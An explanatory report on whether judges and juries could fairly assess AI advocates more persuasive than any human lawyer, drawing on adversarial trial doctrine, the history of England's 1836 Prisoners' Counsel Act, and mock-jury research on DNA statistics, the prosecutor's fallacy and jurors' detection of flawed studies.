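# Whether human judges and juries can evaluate superhuman AI advocacy

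## What adversarial trials ask of judges and juries

In an adversarial trial, two opposing parties find the evidence, choose the witnesses and make the arguments, and a neutral judge, panel of judges or jury decides between them. This is the usual form of trial in common law countries, such as England and the United States. The underlying assumption, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime in *The role of prosecutors*, is that competition between the two sides is the best way to reach the truth. Much then depends on the judges or jurors who decide the case. Adversarial trials developed with human advocates on both sides. An AI system that argued better than any human lawyer would not formally change the task of judges and juries, but could make it much harder, or in some respects easier.

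### The division of labour

In an inquisitorial system, which is usually contrasted with an adversarial one, judges investigate the case, call witnesses and gather evidence themselves. The barrister Leslie Thomas treats the difference as a spectrum (Thomas (2023), in *Does The Adversarial System Serve Us Well?*). England uses an inquisitorial procedure for coroners' inquests into deaths, but lawyers there still fight hard for the findings their clients want. In an ordinary trial, the English judge has a more limited role. Thomas quotes a 1957 judgment in which Lord Denning said that a judge in a civil dispute may not call a witness who might throw light on the facts, and must rely on those the parties call. The advocates present their cases and the judge decides which is stronger. Denning justified this with a remark by Lord Eldon, an earlier Lord Chancellor, that "truth is best discovered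 by powerful statements on both sides of the question".

American federal courts follow a similar rule, the principle of party presentation, under which a court decides only the questions the parties raise. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Clark v. Sweeney* (2025) arose from a Maryland murder trial in which the jury had to consider whether the defendant could have fired the fatal shot from where he stood. One juror went to look at the scene himself. The trial court dismissed him, and the other eleven jurors convicted. After years of appeals, a federal appeals court ordered a new trial on a ground the prisoner had never argued. The Supreme Court reversed because the state had had no chance to respond to that ground. Six months later, in *Margolin v. NAIJ* (2026), a dispute over a speech policy for immigration judges, the Court reversed the same appeals court for the same error and described courts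 as "essentially passive instruments of government". A juror may not go to the scene to check an angle of fire, and a judge may not decide a case on a better argument that no party has raised, so the tribunal will mostly never learn what the advocates leave out.

For this reason Thomas thinks the system is fairest when the lawyers are evenly matched, an ideal lawyers call "equality of arms". He concedes that practice often falls short of it, since wealthy people and corporations can hire the best advocates. The Australian judge Ray Finkelstein, whom Thomas cites, is harsher, arguing that the parties' self-interest does not help the search for truth when lawyers routinely discredit testimony whether or not it is true, exploit an incompetent opponent, and use rhetoric to obscure the facts. He is criticizing human lawyers, and a more capable advocate could do more of all these things.

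The tribunal may accept a claim without being certain of it. A standard of proof sets how strongly the evidence must favour the claim. The Ninth Circuit's *1.6 Burden of Proof*, a model instruction for federal juries in the western United States, requires a party in a civil case to persuade jurors that its claim is "more probably true than not true". For criminal cases, the same court's *6.5 Reasonable Doubt* requires proof that leaves jurors "firmly convinced" of guilt, though not proof beyond all possible doubt. English judges tell jurors to convict only if the prosecution has made them "sure". New Law Journal reports that the December 2025 edition of the judges' guidance keeps that wording.

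People differ over what such words require. *The Crown Court Compendium and the criminal standard of proof* (McKeown, 2022) describes a survey in which the legal scholar Michael Zander asked members of the public how probable guilt would have to be before they felt sure. Three quarters wanted at least 90%, but 5% would accept less than 70%. They had no case to consider and no fellow jurors to argue with, so answers may vary less in a real jury room. A newer survey, which New Law Journal also reports, found the opposite danger, that jurors take "sure" to mean absolutely certain.

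The standard of proof affects how much an advocate's skill can achieve. In a close civil case, a small advantage in persuasion decides the outcome. In a criminal trial, the defense needs to preserve only one reasonable doubt, while the prosecution has to remove them all. If jurors are unsure how high the standard is, a skilled advocate can also influence how they interpret it.

### What the tribunal must be able to do

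Leaving the decision to a passive tribunal makes sense only if the tribunal can understand the evidence and arguments, and can give strong evidence more weight than weak evidence. Researchers call the first ability comprehension and measure it with questions that have right answers. The second ability is sensitivity. A juror who believes every expert lacks it, and so does a sceptical juror who doubts every expert equally.

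A tribunal must also be open to argument without simply following the better speaker. A judge whom no argument can move does not give a fair hearing, because a right to be heard is worth little unless the listener might change their mind. But a judge who agrees with whoever spoke last, or whoever spoke best, lets the advocates decide the case. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) starts from this tension and tests AI models as judges of legal disputes. It defines persuadability as how far a judge's decision depends on who argues a side and not on which side it is. A low score is not always a good sign, because some judges stay unmoved after working out the answer for themselves, while others cannot tell a good argument from a bad one and decide more or less at random.

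Disagreement between expert witnesses strains all these abilities. In 1901 Learned Hand, an American lawyer and later a celebrated judge, asked how jurors could choose between two experts when each spoke from "an experience confessedly foreign in kind to their own". The parties call experts because jurors lack the relevant knowledge, but jurors need that knowledge to choose between experts who contradict each other.

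Hans and Saks (2018) point out in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* that judges face the puzzle too, both when they decide a case without a jury and when they act as gatekeepers, screening expert evidence before a jury may hear it. They quote a 1995 federal appeals opinion whose author admitted that judges are "largely untrained in science and certainly no match for any of the witnesses". The philosopher Susan Haack recounts in *An Epistemologist in the Bramble-Bush* that Justice Stephen Breyer of the Supreme Court had much the same worry about gatekeeping.

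Saks (2023) considers it largely an illusion that jurors can choose between experts by asking which one seems more credible. Jurors want to know whose account is more accurate and complete, and an expert's credentials or confident manner are at best indirect signs of that. Psychologists call such signs peripheral cues because they lie outside the content of the argument. The law also relies on the oath and on cross-examination, and philosophers have proposed further indirect tests that a layperson might use.

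In *Juries Judging Science*, Hans (2025) gives the more practical reply that a tribunal needs to understand testimony only well enough to apply it to the facts, not as well as a specialist would. She cites a trade secrets trial in which complex chemistry seemed to mystify the jurors. The legal scholar Richard Lempert studied the case and nevertheless found their preferred verdicts sensible, with one exception, because a fair result did not seem to require a scientist's understanding. This is reassuring only for cases where the verdict does not depend on the difficult material.

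Hand was writing about expert witnesses. Advocates were a smaller worry because a lawyer was usually a layperson in chemistry too, and had to understand the case before explaining it to anyone else. An AI advocate need not be a layperson, so the gap in knowledge that Hand saw between jurors and experts could also exist between jurors and advocates.

### Three meanings of superhuman advocacy

Superhuman advocacy is argument by an AI system that persuades decision-makers more than the best human advocates could on the same case. An AI could do this by presenting the same points more persuasively, or by finding sound points that humans would miss. Suttle and Lillis draw this distinction for advocates in general. They suggest that a new point plausibly improves the decision, whereas presenting an old one more convincingly makes the judge more likely to agree without adding information. An AI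 might also construct sound arguments that are too long or difficult for a judge or jury to follow, and these would persuade them only if they took the arguments on trust.

In a hypothetical case, a fire destroys a bakery overnight. The owner sues the manufacturer of the bakery's refrigerator, claiming that a faulty compressor started the fire. The manufacturer blames old wiring in the wall. Each side calls a fire investigator, and the two disagree about the burn marks. The jury must decide whether the refrigerator more probably than not caused the fire.

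Suppose first that only the owner has an AI advocate, and that it only presents the existing evidence better. It arranges the burn marks into a sequence that jurors can picture, and it answers each doubt as it arises. If the refrigerator did start the fire, and the jurors would otherwise have got lost in the testimony, this leads them to the right verdict. To that extent Suttle and Lillis are a little too strict about presentation, since an explanation that jurors understand gives them something they can use. But if the wiring was to blame, the same skill leads them to the wrong verdict, and they couldn't tell from the experience of being persuaded that it was wrong. If the company has an equally good advocate, the two may cancel out, leaving the verdict to depend on the evidence, as Eldon would have hoped. Both cases may instead sound excellent, and jurors may be worse at telling the weak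 one from the strong one than they would have been with two mediocre lawyers.

Discovery looks more promising. The company's AI reads four years of data from the building's electricity meter, more than a human lawyer would have had time for, and finds that the refrigerator stopped drawing power an hour before the fire. A juror can understand that in a minute. But an advocate looks for evidence that helps its own client. Suppose the same data also show the refrigerator cutting out on three nights that month, a sign of the fault the owner alleges. The company's advocate has no reason to draw attention to this, the owner's human lawyer does not notice it, and the judge may not look for it.

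True testimony can mislead a jury when neither side adds the facts that qualify it. Hans describes an asbestos trial, also from Lempert's research, in which the plaintiffs' expert testified that the lung disease asbestosis gets worse over time. The defence called no witness to explain how much its course varies from person to person, and the jury awarded damages on the expectation that every plaintiff would become as ill as the worst affected. If both sides in the bakery case had an AI advocate, each could supply what the other left out, and the jury might learn more of the truth than it would in any trial argued by humans. This is the strongest argument for AI advocacy, provided that the jury can keep track of everything the two advocates find.

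Arguments that judges and jurors cannot follow raise a different problem. Suppose the company's AI reconstructs the fire through several thousand linked calculations of heat and airflow, and shows that it began inside the wall. Every step is correct, but neither the jurors nor the judge can check it. If they disregard the reconstruction, they reject a sound proof. If they accept it on trust, they are right only by luck, because they would also have accepted an equally imposing reconstruction that contained a mistake.

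An AI on the owner's side could help the jury by finding the one doubtful assumption, perhaps that the kitchen door was shut. The jury would then have to decide whether the door was shut, which it is well able to do. But the owner's AI could instead reply with a rival reconstruction of the same length. The jurors would then be in the position Hand described, with AIs in place of the experts.

### Measuring a tribunal's competence

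Researchers can stipulate what caused the fire in an invented case, but not in a real trial, where the parties went to court over facts that nobody could settle between them. Hans notes that many cases have no single correct verdict, since the outcome also depends on which witnesses the jurors believe and how they interpret the facts. Some American juries have found for people who blame the weed killer Roundup for their cancer, and others have found for the manufacturer. A judge who presided over one of these trials wrote that there was credible evidence on both sides. Researchers therefore cannot just count right and wrong verdicts, so they measure other things.

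In comprehension tests, jurors or mock jurors answer factual questions about the evidence they have heard, and each answer is clearly right or wrong. But someone can pass and still weigh the evidence badly, or fail questions about the chemistry, for example, and still reach a sensible verdict.

Sensitivity tests come closer to measuring judgement. An experimenter runs two versions of a mock trial, one with a sound scientific study and one with a flawed study, and checks whether the verdicts differ. This shows whether people react to the flaws the experimenter thought to plant, but it is weaker evidence of how they would manage against an advocate exceptionally good at hiding flaws.

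Studies of agreement between judge and jury have the advantage of using real trials. Researchers ask the presiding judge what verdict he or she would have given and compare it with the jury's. Hans defends the comparison by arguing that the judge is the realistic alternative to the jury, but grants that judges can be wrong too. That possibility is a serious weakness when the advocacy is superhuman, because an argument that misled both judge and jury would not lower their rate of agreement.

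Tasks with known answers avoid this trouble. The experimenter picks a question with an established answer, has advocates argue over it, and counts how often the judge gets it right, so a persuasive falsehood shows up as an error. But these tasks differ from courtroom cases. Suttle and Lillis explain that on easy legal questions, one can check whether argument brings people to the right answer more often, but on hard questions, where competent lawyers disagree, there is no agreed answer to check against. For hard questions, they measure persuadability by assigning advocates to sides at random and seeing whether some of them win much more than half the time. This shows how much the choice of advocate mattered, but not whether the better advocate drew the judge towards the truth or away from it.

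## Eighteenth-century fears that defence lawyers would overpower English juries

Until 1836, English law protected juries from skilful defence lawyers by barring those lawyers from addressing the jury in felony trials. Felonies were serious crimes, from theft to murder, and many carried the death penalty. The accused could have a lawyer argue a doubtful point of law but had to answer the facts alone. Lawyers could address the jury for the prosecution, for anyone accused of a misdemeanour (a lesser offence), and for either side in a civil suit. Politicians and lawyers argued for decades about whether juries would cope without the rule, and historians have since tried to find out what happened after it was abolished.

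### Why an honest defence needed no lawyer

William Hawkins made the best-known argument for the rule in a 1721 treatise on criminal law. An honest defence, he wrote, required "no manner of Skill". He argued that an innocent person's artless manner would move a jury more than the eloquence of someone speaking on another's behalf, and that guilty people who had to speak for themselves would often give themselves away by their speech and expression.

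Later writers mostly ridiculed Hawkins's view. Lemmings (2005), in *Criminal trial procedure in eighteenth-century England*, thinks they misunderstood how trials worked in his day. Most defendants had little to say because someone had caught them in the act or with the stolen goods. Trials were informal arguments between the accuser, the accused and the judge, and jurors joined in. At a burglary trial in 1732, an accomplice testified that the defendant had returned to the same house a third time in one night, after a woman had called out and disturbed them. A juror asked how he had the nerve. Jurors were also experienced. *Understanding the Short History of Plea Bargaining* describes two panels of twelve hearing as many as a hundred felony trials in a few days at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, often reaching verdicts without leaving the room.

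Lawyers offered two further reasons for restricting defence counsel in felony cases. The seventeenth-century judge Edward Coke held that the evidence in such cases ought to be so clear that nobody could contradict it, which would leave defence counsel with nothing to do. In practice, the evidence was often less clear. Others said that the judge acted as the prisoner's counsel, but he knew only what was in the prosecution's papers and had never spoken to the prisoner.

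### How lawyers got in

Parliament made the first exception in 1696, when it allowed counsel to people accused of treason. Judges had openly favoured the Crown in a series of political trials, and few people still trusted them to protect the accused. For felonies, the judges themselves began the change in the 1730s, when some of them started letting defence lawyers question witnesses, though not address the jury. American courts moved sooner, and *The Origins of Adversary Criminal Trial in America* (Larson, 2023) credits Pennsylvania with taking the lead in 1701.

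The legal historian John Langbein gives the most influential account of why English judges began admitting defence lawyers to criminal trials in *The Origins of Adversary Criminal Trial* (2003). As Lemmings summarises it, government departments had begun paying lawyers to prosecute, and a run of scandals had exposed thief-takers who invented evidence and coached witnesses to collect the rewards for convictions. The judges seem to have concluded that juries might convict innocent people on such evidence, and allowed defence lawyers to test it. Langbein has to infer the judges' motive, but if he is right, they first admitted defence lawyers to protect juries from being misled.

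The judges meant this as a limited concession, since counsel could only examine witnesses and the accused would still have to answer the charge in person. Langbein argues that lawyers defeated the plan and took over the trial. In 1790 William Garrow, a leading defence barrister, represented a coachman accused of stealing a harness from his former employer. Garrow implied through his questions that the harness was in place of unpaid wages and that the employer was vindictive. He then called no witnesses and advised his client to say nothing, and the judge directed the jury to acquit.

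Other lawyers disguised speeches to the jury as legal objections. According to Hansard, the printed record of parliamentary debates, the barrister Thomas Denman told the Commons that a judge had asked an Irish colleague whether he was addressing the court or the jury. The colleague replied that he was addressing the court, "but I hope the jury will hear me".

### What Parliament feared

Denman was speaking in 1824, when the MP George Lamb proposed letting counsel address the jury for anyone accused of felony. The Commons refused by 80 votes to 50. Hansard's *Counsel for Persons Prosecuted for Felony* covers a second attempt in 1826, which also failed.

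Some opponents feared that guilty people would go free. The Irish barrister John Henry North pointed out that verdicts had to be unanimous, so an advocate needed to win over only one juror. He warned that a skilful speaker could spend hours enlarging a "little speck" of doubt in the feeblest juror's mind until it blotted out that juror's reason. Robert Peel, the Home Secretary, repeated the point in 1826. He suggested that Scotland could safely let counsel speak because a majority of eight to seven was enough to convict there.

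Sir John Copley, the Attorney-General, was more worried about the accused. If the defence made a speech, the prosecution would usually get to reply, and he had seen civil cases in which the last speech left an impression that the judge tried and failed to remove. Lawyers in civil cases therefore held back useful witnesses, since calling them would give the other side a reply. Copley said he had often done this himself, against his clients' wishes. Nicholas Tindal, another barrister in the Commons, added that judges owed their posts to legal knowledge more than eloquence, and might be no match for a gifted advocate. He also expected prosecutors to hire the best speakers, since they had more money than most prisoners.

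These were experienced lawyers describing juries they had watched, so their testimony deserves some weight. But they remembered the cases in which a speech seemed to win, and could not know what the same jury would have decided without it. North also predicted that jurors would hear a paid advocate "with doubt and hesitation", which is hard to reconcile with his picture of a juror whose reason a paid advocate destroys.

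The supporters had evidence from jurors who had served at the Old Bailey. In a petition that Lamb presented, the jurors said that the prosecution's opening speech too often left a worse impression of the prisoner than the evidence alone would have, and asked Parliament to let the defence answer it. North dismissed this as a single petition from a few gentlemen. Still, the jurors were describing an effect on themselves, which people are usually slow to admit.

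Opponents of the change replied that prosecutors gave only a dry statement of facts. Stephen Lushington, a lawyer who supported the change, recalled the murder trial of a man named Patch, at which the prosecutor spoke for an hour and twenty minutes without any appeal to passion. He fitted the circumstances together so well that they led the jury step by step to the conclusion that Patch was guilty, and lawyers afterwards called it one of his "hanging speeches". Henry Brougham made a similar point in 1826, arguing that a bare arrangement of circumstances could give jurors so vivid a picture that they imagined they saw the prisoner committing the crime. On this account, the old rule had never kept persuasion out of felony trials, because it let the prosecutor persuade the jury with nobody trained to answer him.

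The rule did not make skill irrelevant on the prisoner's side either. Sir James Mackintosh, a campaigner for milder criminal laws, said that it made acquittal depend on the prisoner's own talent, so that a clever criminal might escape while an innocent person who spoke badly was hanged. The usual example was John Thurtell, a murderer whose speech in his own defence had recently won him public admiration, although he was convicted.

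By 1836 Copley had become Lord Lyndhurst and changed his mind. Hansard records him moving the bill in the House of Lords and admitting that he had exaggerated its dangers. He had heard animated speeches in misdemeanour trials while juries sat as calm spectators. Scotland and the United States let counsel speak in felony cases without the evils predicted for England. One opponent replied that July, also in Hansard, that juries gave as many wrong verdicts in misdemeanour trials as in felony trials, so speeches plainly did not help. Misdemeanour trials were the right comparison, but neither man had any figures.

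Lord Wynford, a former judge, described a case in which he had sentenced a man to death for a murder at Melton Mowbray, partly because a witness said that the man had left Barnsley, in Yorkshire, just in time to commit it. The prisoner's attorney then told Wynford that the witness had the right day but the wrong week, and the employer's books proved it. Wynford took this to show the need for speeches by counsel. It seems a better argument for investigation, because the books would have saved the prisoner even if they had been presented plainly.

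The question closest to this report's, whether judges could evaluate the lawyers' arguments, got the least attention. Magistrates' chairmen, who presided over many lesser felony trials, would now have to separate sophistry from sound argument when they addressed the jury, and critics doubted that they could. Denman, by then a lord and a senior judge, was convinced that there would be no difficulty, but he gave no reason.

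The Prisoners' Counsel Act passed that summer and let anyone accused of felony make a full defence through a lawyer. According to Hansard, the Lords voted 24 to 14 against giving the prisoner's counsel the last word, even though Copley's strongest objection in the 1820s had been the power of a prosecutor's closing reply.

### What happened to verdicts

Defence lawyers had spread slowly. According to Legal History Blog's *Gallanis on Counsel at the Old Bailey* (2009), their numbers grew noticeably in the last quarter of the eighteenth century, for reasons the legal historian Thomas Gallanis calls a persistent mystery. Lemmings, drawing on research by Langbein and the historian John Beattie, reports that two-thirds of Old Bailey trials in 1800 still had no lawyers. Beattie and Langbein both caution that the printed trial reports behind such counts omit some of the lawyers who took part. The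 true share of trials without lawyers was therefore probably lower.

Juries had acquitted many defendants before the Act. London Lives' *The Criminal Trial*, a guide to eighteenth-century court records, calls the number remarkably large given the odds against defendants. To find out what the Act changed, historians need to compare the cases it affected with cases it did not.

*The Right to Counsel*, by the economists McCannon and Porreca (2022), uses records of about 135,000 Old Bailey defendants between 1796 and 1876 to compare felonies with lesser crimes for which defendants could already have full counsel. Lyndhurst and his opponent had tried to make a similar comparison from memory. Anything else that made juries harsher or more lenient across the board should have affected both groups. North had feared a surge in acquittals, but after 1836 the conviction rate for felonies, which averaged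 75% over the whole period, rose by about 2.5 percentage points relative to the rate for lesser crimes.

Lawyers may still have helped the people who hired them. Over the whole period, defendants with a detectable lawyer were about 8.5 percentage points less likely to be convicted. But they may have had more money or better cases, so the gap does not measure the effect of advocacy.

The rise in convictions is harder to explain, because it also appeared in cases with no detectable defence lawyer. That counts against Copley's theory that the prosecution's replies would hurt defendants, since without a defence speech there was nothing to reply to. In the published version of the study, McCannon and Porreca (2025) suggest that jurors became readier to believe the evidence once a lawyer could challenge it. This is a guess about what jurors were thinking, but it fits Lushington's 1824 complaint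 that jurors acquitted some guilty people out of pity for their helplessness.

The finding has limits. The researchers detected lawyers by searching the printed reports for words such as "cross-examined", so they missed any whom the reporter left out. Parts of the analysis count guilty pleas as convictions, but a plea is not evidence of how a jury handled a speech. The effect had also disappeared by the late 1850s. A higher conviction rate could mean that juries were more accurate or merely harsher, and we cannot determine which, because no record can establish who was guilty.

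### How the trial adapted

By the time Parliament let defence lawyers address juries, courts had already limited what both sides could present. Judges increasingly excluded hearsay, which is testimony about what someone else said. They came to expect the prosecution to prove its case before the accused had to answer, and after 1750 they began telling jurors about reasonable doubt. Some of these rules existed before defence lawyers took part in trials, but Lemmings credits the lawyers with pressing judges until the rules became settled law. In civil trials, judges could also call a special jury of merchants for a commercial dispute.

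The bar developed restraints of its own. Custom already required prosecutors to keep to the facts because the prisoner had no lawyer to answer them, and May's *The Bar and the Old Bailey, 1750-1850* traces the growth of professional standards among the barristers who worked there. For a generation after 1836, speeches were still often melodramatic and full of biblical allusions, and lawyers were rude to one another in court, so opponents had been right on that point. Manners improved in the second half of the nineteenth century, under pressure from judges, public opinion and the profession itself.

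This protection reduced jurors' own part in the trial. In 1732, a juror with a doubt could ask the witness about it. By the 1820s, Lemmings writes, jurors had become interested but passive spectators who heard what the lawyers chose to put before them. Judges lost influence too, because counsel now did much of the questioning that judges had once done. Modern jurors, whom a court may dismiss for visiting the scene of a shooting, are passive partly because of changes in this period.

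### From barristers to AI advocates

The Old Bailey jurors' petition is the part of this history most relevant to AI. The jurors thought they could cope with advocacy if both sides had it, but hearing a trained speaker on only one side troubled them. Jurors would be in the same position if the prosecution had an AI advocate and the defendant did not. Parliament could instead have restricted the prosecution's lawyers, which the Solicitor-General said in both debates he would prefer to letting the defence's lawyers speak. A court today could likewise refuse AI advocacy to both sides. *The Prisoners' Counsel Act 1836* (Griffiths, 2014) criticises historians who treat the Act as an inevitable step towards adversarial trial.

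The reassuring part of this history depends on conditions that may not hold again. The barristers on the two sides were human and usually close in ability. Most judges had been barristers themselves, so when Lyndhurst trusted them to expose sophistry calmly in summing up, he was relying on people who had used the same techniques. No judge will have comparable experience of the techniques of an AI advocate more skilled than any human.

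Judges also had time to work out rules case by case before the typical jury faced a defence advocate. Defence counsel began cross-examining witnesses a century before they began making speeches, and most defendants still had no lawyer in 1900. AI advocates could reach ordinary trials much faster.

Above all, jurors could understand what the barristers said. Opponents of the 1836 Act worried about eloquence, pity and which side would have the last word. They did not claim that jurors would struggle to follow a defence speech, and Tindal thought that whether a man had broken into a house was a plain matter of fact. We can learn something from this history about an AI that makes familiar arguments more persuasively, but almost nothing about an argument like the AI's reconstruction of the bakery fire, because no Victorian jury had to decide whether to believe a speech that nobody in the courtroom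 could check.

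## Mock-trial experiments on scientific and statistical evidence

Lyndhurst and his opponents argued from memory about how juries responded to advocates. In mock trials, researchers can test jurors' comprehension and sensitivity directly. Many of these experiments use scientific or statistical evidence because jurors' mistakes about it are often easy to identify.

### A robbery trial before sixty juries

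*Testing the Effects of Selected Jury Trial Innovations on Juror Comprehension* (Dann, Hans and Kaye, 2004) describes an unusually realistic experiment with 480 people who had reported for jury duty in Wilmington, Delaware, but were not needed that day. In a courthouse conference room, they watched a 70-minute video of a trial, then deliberated in juries of eight. They answered questions about the evidence after the video and again after the verdict.

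The researchers adapted the case from a real one in Connecticut. A masked gunman robs a bank and drops his sweatshirt as he runs. Police find two hairs in the hood, and an anonymous caller leads them to a suspect. The FBI compares the mitochondrial DNA in the hairs with the suspect's. This kind of DNA lies outside the cell nucleus and survives in samples too small for ordinary DNA testing, but everyone in the same maternal line shares it. A match narrows the list of possible suspects but can't identify one person. The researchers kept the other evidence weak so that the verdict would depend on the DNA.

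An FBI analyst testified that the suspect's DNA matched and that the test would exclude 99.98% of white people, which left about six white men in the area who could have been the robber. The defence's expert, a geneticist, put the number at about 57. She argued that the count should include men whose DNA differed at a single point, because the FBI never excludes them. One person can carry two slightly different sequences, a condition called heteroplasmy, so a single difference doesn't rule someone out.

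Each lawyer then made a false claim. The defence lawyer said the DNA was irrelevant because so many other men might match. The prosecutor said heteroplasmy was irrelevant because the defendant did not have it, although the issue was how many other men the test would fail to exclude. The researchers wanted to see who would accept these claims.

Jurors understood the biology fairly well. On eight questions, they averaged 5.6 correct answers before deliberation and 5.8 after. Education affected scores most, and Hans reports that jurors with less schooling gained most from deliberating. As a test, the researchers had the defendant mention a half-brother with the same father but a different mother. Nobody in the trial explained that this man's mitochondrial DNA would be different from the defendant's, yet 90% of the jurors worked it out.

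The jurors had more trouble with the lawyers' claims. On the questionnaire, about two-thirds rejected the prosecutor's argument about heteroplasmy, but jurors repeated it in the recorded deliberations (Hans, Kaye and colleagues, 2007, *Science in the Jury Box*). One set aside the near matches because the defendant had no heteroplasmy, and concluded, "Which leads me back to the 99.98% that it was from him." This juror remembered the testimony well but drew two wrong conclusions from it.

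Deliberation helped more with facts than with reasoning. The share of jurors who knew what counts as a match rose from 59% to 66%, but the share who rejected the defence lawyer's false claim that the DNA evidence was irrelevant stayed at 51%. The share who correctly rejected the statement that the DNA showed "about a 1% chance" that someone else had committed the crime fell from 43% to 32%. Some jurors who did not reject this statement may have come to believe in the defendant's guilt because of the other evidence, but the statement was about what the DNA showed.

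All sixty juries had watched the same video, and 20 convicted, 26 acquitted and 14 could not agree.

### Two opposite mistakes about a match

The statement about a 1% chance tests for the prosecutor's fallacy. Experts usually report a DNA match with a random match probability, the chance that a person picked at random would match the trace from the crime scene. The fallacy is to read this number as the chance that the defendant is innocent. *Statistics in the Jury Box* (Kaye, Hans and colleagues, 2007) compares it to assuming that nearly all Spanish speakers are Peruvian because nearly all Peruvians speak Spanish.

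Suppose a burglar leaves blood on a broken window, and he must be one of 20,000 men in the town. The random match probability is 1 in 1,000. The police test one of these men more or less at random, and he matches. Someone who commits the prosecutor's fallacy will say that he is 99.9% certain to be the source of the blood. But about 20 of the 19,999 innocent men would also match. With the burglar, that makes 21 matching men, and no other evidence yet singles out the defendant, so the probability that he is the source is about 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

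The opposite mistake, the defence attorney's fallacy, is to conclude that the match is worthless because the same 21 men would fit it. Kaye and colleagues prefer to call this the relevance fallacy. The match narrows the field from 20,000 men to 21, which matters a great deal once there is other evidence. Suppose a neighbour saw that the burglar had a scarred chin, as do the defendant and about 1 man in 100. The scar alone would fit about 200 innocent men, so the probability that the defendant was the burglar would be about 0.5%. With the DNA match as well, it would be about 83%.

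Bayes's theorem, the rule in probability for updating a belief on new evidence, gives these results:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × (probability of the evidence if he is the source ÷ probability of the evidence if he is not)

Before the test, the odds are 1 to 19,999. The true source is certain to match, and anyone else has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching, so the match multiplies the odds by 1,000 and brings them to about 1 to 20. The scar multiplies them by another 100, making them 5 to 1, or a probability of 83%. This assumes that the neighbour saw correctly and that men with this DNA are no more likely than others to have scars.

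It also assumes that the laboratory never makes a mistake. If the laboratory would wrongly report a match for 1 innocent man in 100, a match multiplies the odds by only about 91, and the final probability falls from 83% to about 31%. Jurors therefore have good reason to worry about laboratory errors. Kaye and colleagues cite an experiment in which some mock jurors heard only a random match probability of one in a billion, while others also learned the laboratory's error rate. Those who heard only the match probability convicted twice as often. An advocate could produce that effect by leaving out the error rate, without saying anything false.

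In the robbery trial, 48% of the jurors agreed before deliberation that the DNA left about a 1% chance that someone else was guilty, and 40% agreed with the defence lawyer that the match was worthless. This makes the prosecutor's fallacy look more common, but Kaye and colleagues think 48% greatly overstates how many jurors committed it, because a juror who considered guilt and innocence equally likely before hearing about the DNA could properly arrive at about 1%.

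To estimate how many jurors had actually committed the fallacy, Kaye and colleagues first looked at those who accepted that the test excluded at least 99% of the population. Of these, 55% chose the 1% answer. So did 39% of the jurors who had not accepted the exclusion figure, presumably for some other reason. The difference suggests that about 16% of jurors committed the prosecutor's fallacy, though they admit that the method depends on a big "if". On this estimate, mistakes favouring the defence were more than twice as common as those favouring the prosecution. They conclude that judges need not keep such evidence from juries for fear that jurors will overvalue it.

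However, the comparison was not quite fair, because the defence lawyer in the video argued openly for the relevance fallacy, whereas the researchers kept the prosecutor and the FBI analyst from suggesting the prosecutor's fallacy, as judges require. Earlier experiments had found the relevance fallacy in only 7% to 17% of participants. Those experiments differed in other ways too, but hearing a lawyer argue for the fallacy may explain some of the rise to 40%.

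The wording of the evidence also affects how people interpret it, even when every version is true. In earlier research that Kaye and colleagues review, 5% of participants committed the prosecutor's fallacy after learning that 2% of people had hair like the culprit's, or about 20,000 people in a city of a million. When participants learned that the defendant's hair had a 2% chance of matching if he were innocent, 22% committed the fallacy. Hans adds that people find a probability of .001 more impressive than a frequency of 1 in 1,000.

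Some jurors had no consistent interpretation of the numbers. Besides the statement that there was a 1% chance someone else was guilty, the questionnaire included one that gave the defendant only a 1 in 57 chance of being the robber. The first implies that he is almost certainly guilty and the second that he is almost certainly innocent. Among jurors who had not yet settled on a verdict, 60% agreed with the first and 54% with the second, so at least 14% of them must have agreed with both.

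The experiments that Kaye and colleagues review more often find that people give a DNA match too little weight than too much. Hans and colleagues report that jurors who understood the science better thought guilt more likely. Those who made at least two correct statements about mitochondrial DNA put the probability that the defendant was the robber at 74% on average, compared with 55% for those who could say nothing correct about it. Confusion seems to have helped the defence in this trial, although better-educated jurors may simply trust prosecutors more.

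### Notes, questions, checklists and notebooks

Dann and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether simple aids would help jurors understand the DNA evidence. They divided the juries into six groups of ten. One group had no aids, and another could only take notes. Three groups could take notes and had one other aid: the chance to send questions to DNA experts on standby, a checklist that led them through the DNA issues, or a notebook containing the experts' slides, a glossary and the same checklist. The last group had all of these aids. The table gives average scores out of eight.

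| Aids available | Before deliberation | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.60 | 5.77 |
| Notes | 5.60 | 5.44 |
| Notes and questions | 5.51 | 5.73 |
| Notes and checklist | 5.58 | 5.90 |
| Notes and notebook | 5.88 | 6.00 |
| All of these | 5.60 | 6.14 |

Jurors were enthusiastic about the aids and said they helped, but scores hardly changed. The group given every aid scored only about a third of a question higher than the group given none, and the difference could have been chance. The checklist, the notebook and the full set produced significantly higher scores than notes alone, but that is a weak standard because the juries with only notes had the lowest average.

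Dann and colleagues also compared juries that had each aid with all those that did not, allowing for education. After deliberation, the notebook raised scores by about 0.4 of a question. The checklist's effect was almost as large, but narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Taking notes and asking questions made no detectable difference. No aid had a measurable effect before deliberation, so the notebook may have helped mainly by giving jurors something to consult together, although they rarely mentioned its contents aloud.

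The eight questions mostly tested facts. They included the defence lawyer's fallacy but not the prosecutor's fallacy, so the scores cannot show whether any of the aids would protect jurors from a prosecutor's misleading use of a number.

### Detecting a flawed study

Jurors may understand an expert's testimony and still not notice that the research behind it is unsound. In *I Spy with My Little Eye*, McAuliff and Duckworth (2010) gave 223 jury-eligible adults a written summary of a child sexual abuse trial. The defence called a psychologist who had studied whether suggestive questions distort children's memories. In his study, a medical student gave each child a health check, and a research assistant later asked the child about it.

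Participants read one of four versions. In the sound version, half the children answered neutral questions and half answered suggestive ones. The second version had no control group, because every child answered suggestive questions. The third contained a confound. Its neutral questions were about central details of the health check and its suggestive questions were about minor ones, so either difference might explain the results. In the fourth, the assistant knew what the psychologist expected to find and could have influenced the children's answers, a problem called experimenter bias.

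Participants rated the sound study above the one with no control group, but not significantly above the confounded or biased versions. Most had taken in the relevant facts without seeing why they mattered. When asked, 86% of those who read the confounded version knew which children had answered questions about minor details, and 90% of those who read the biased version knew that the assistant had been told what to expect.

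In an earlier experiment by McAuliff, Margaret Kovera and Narina Nunez, with 248 participants and a sexual harassment case, people also noticed a missing control group but not a confound or experimenter bias. The flaws made no difference to verdicts in either experiment.

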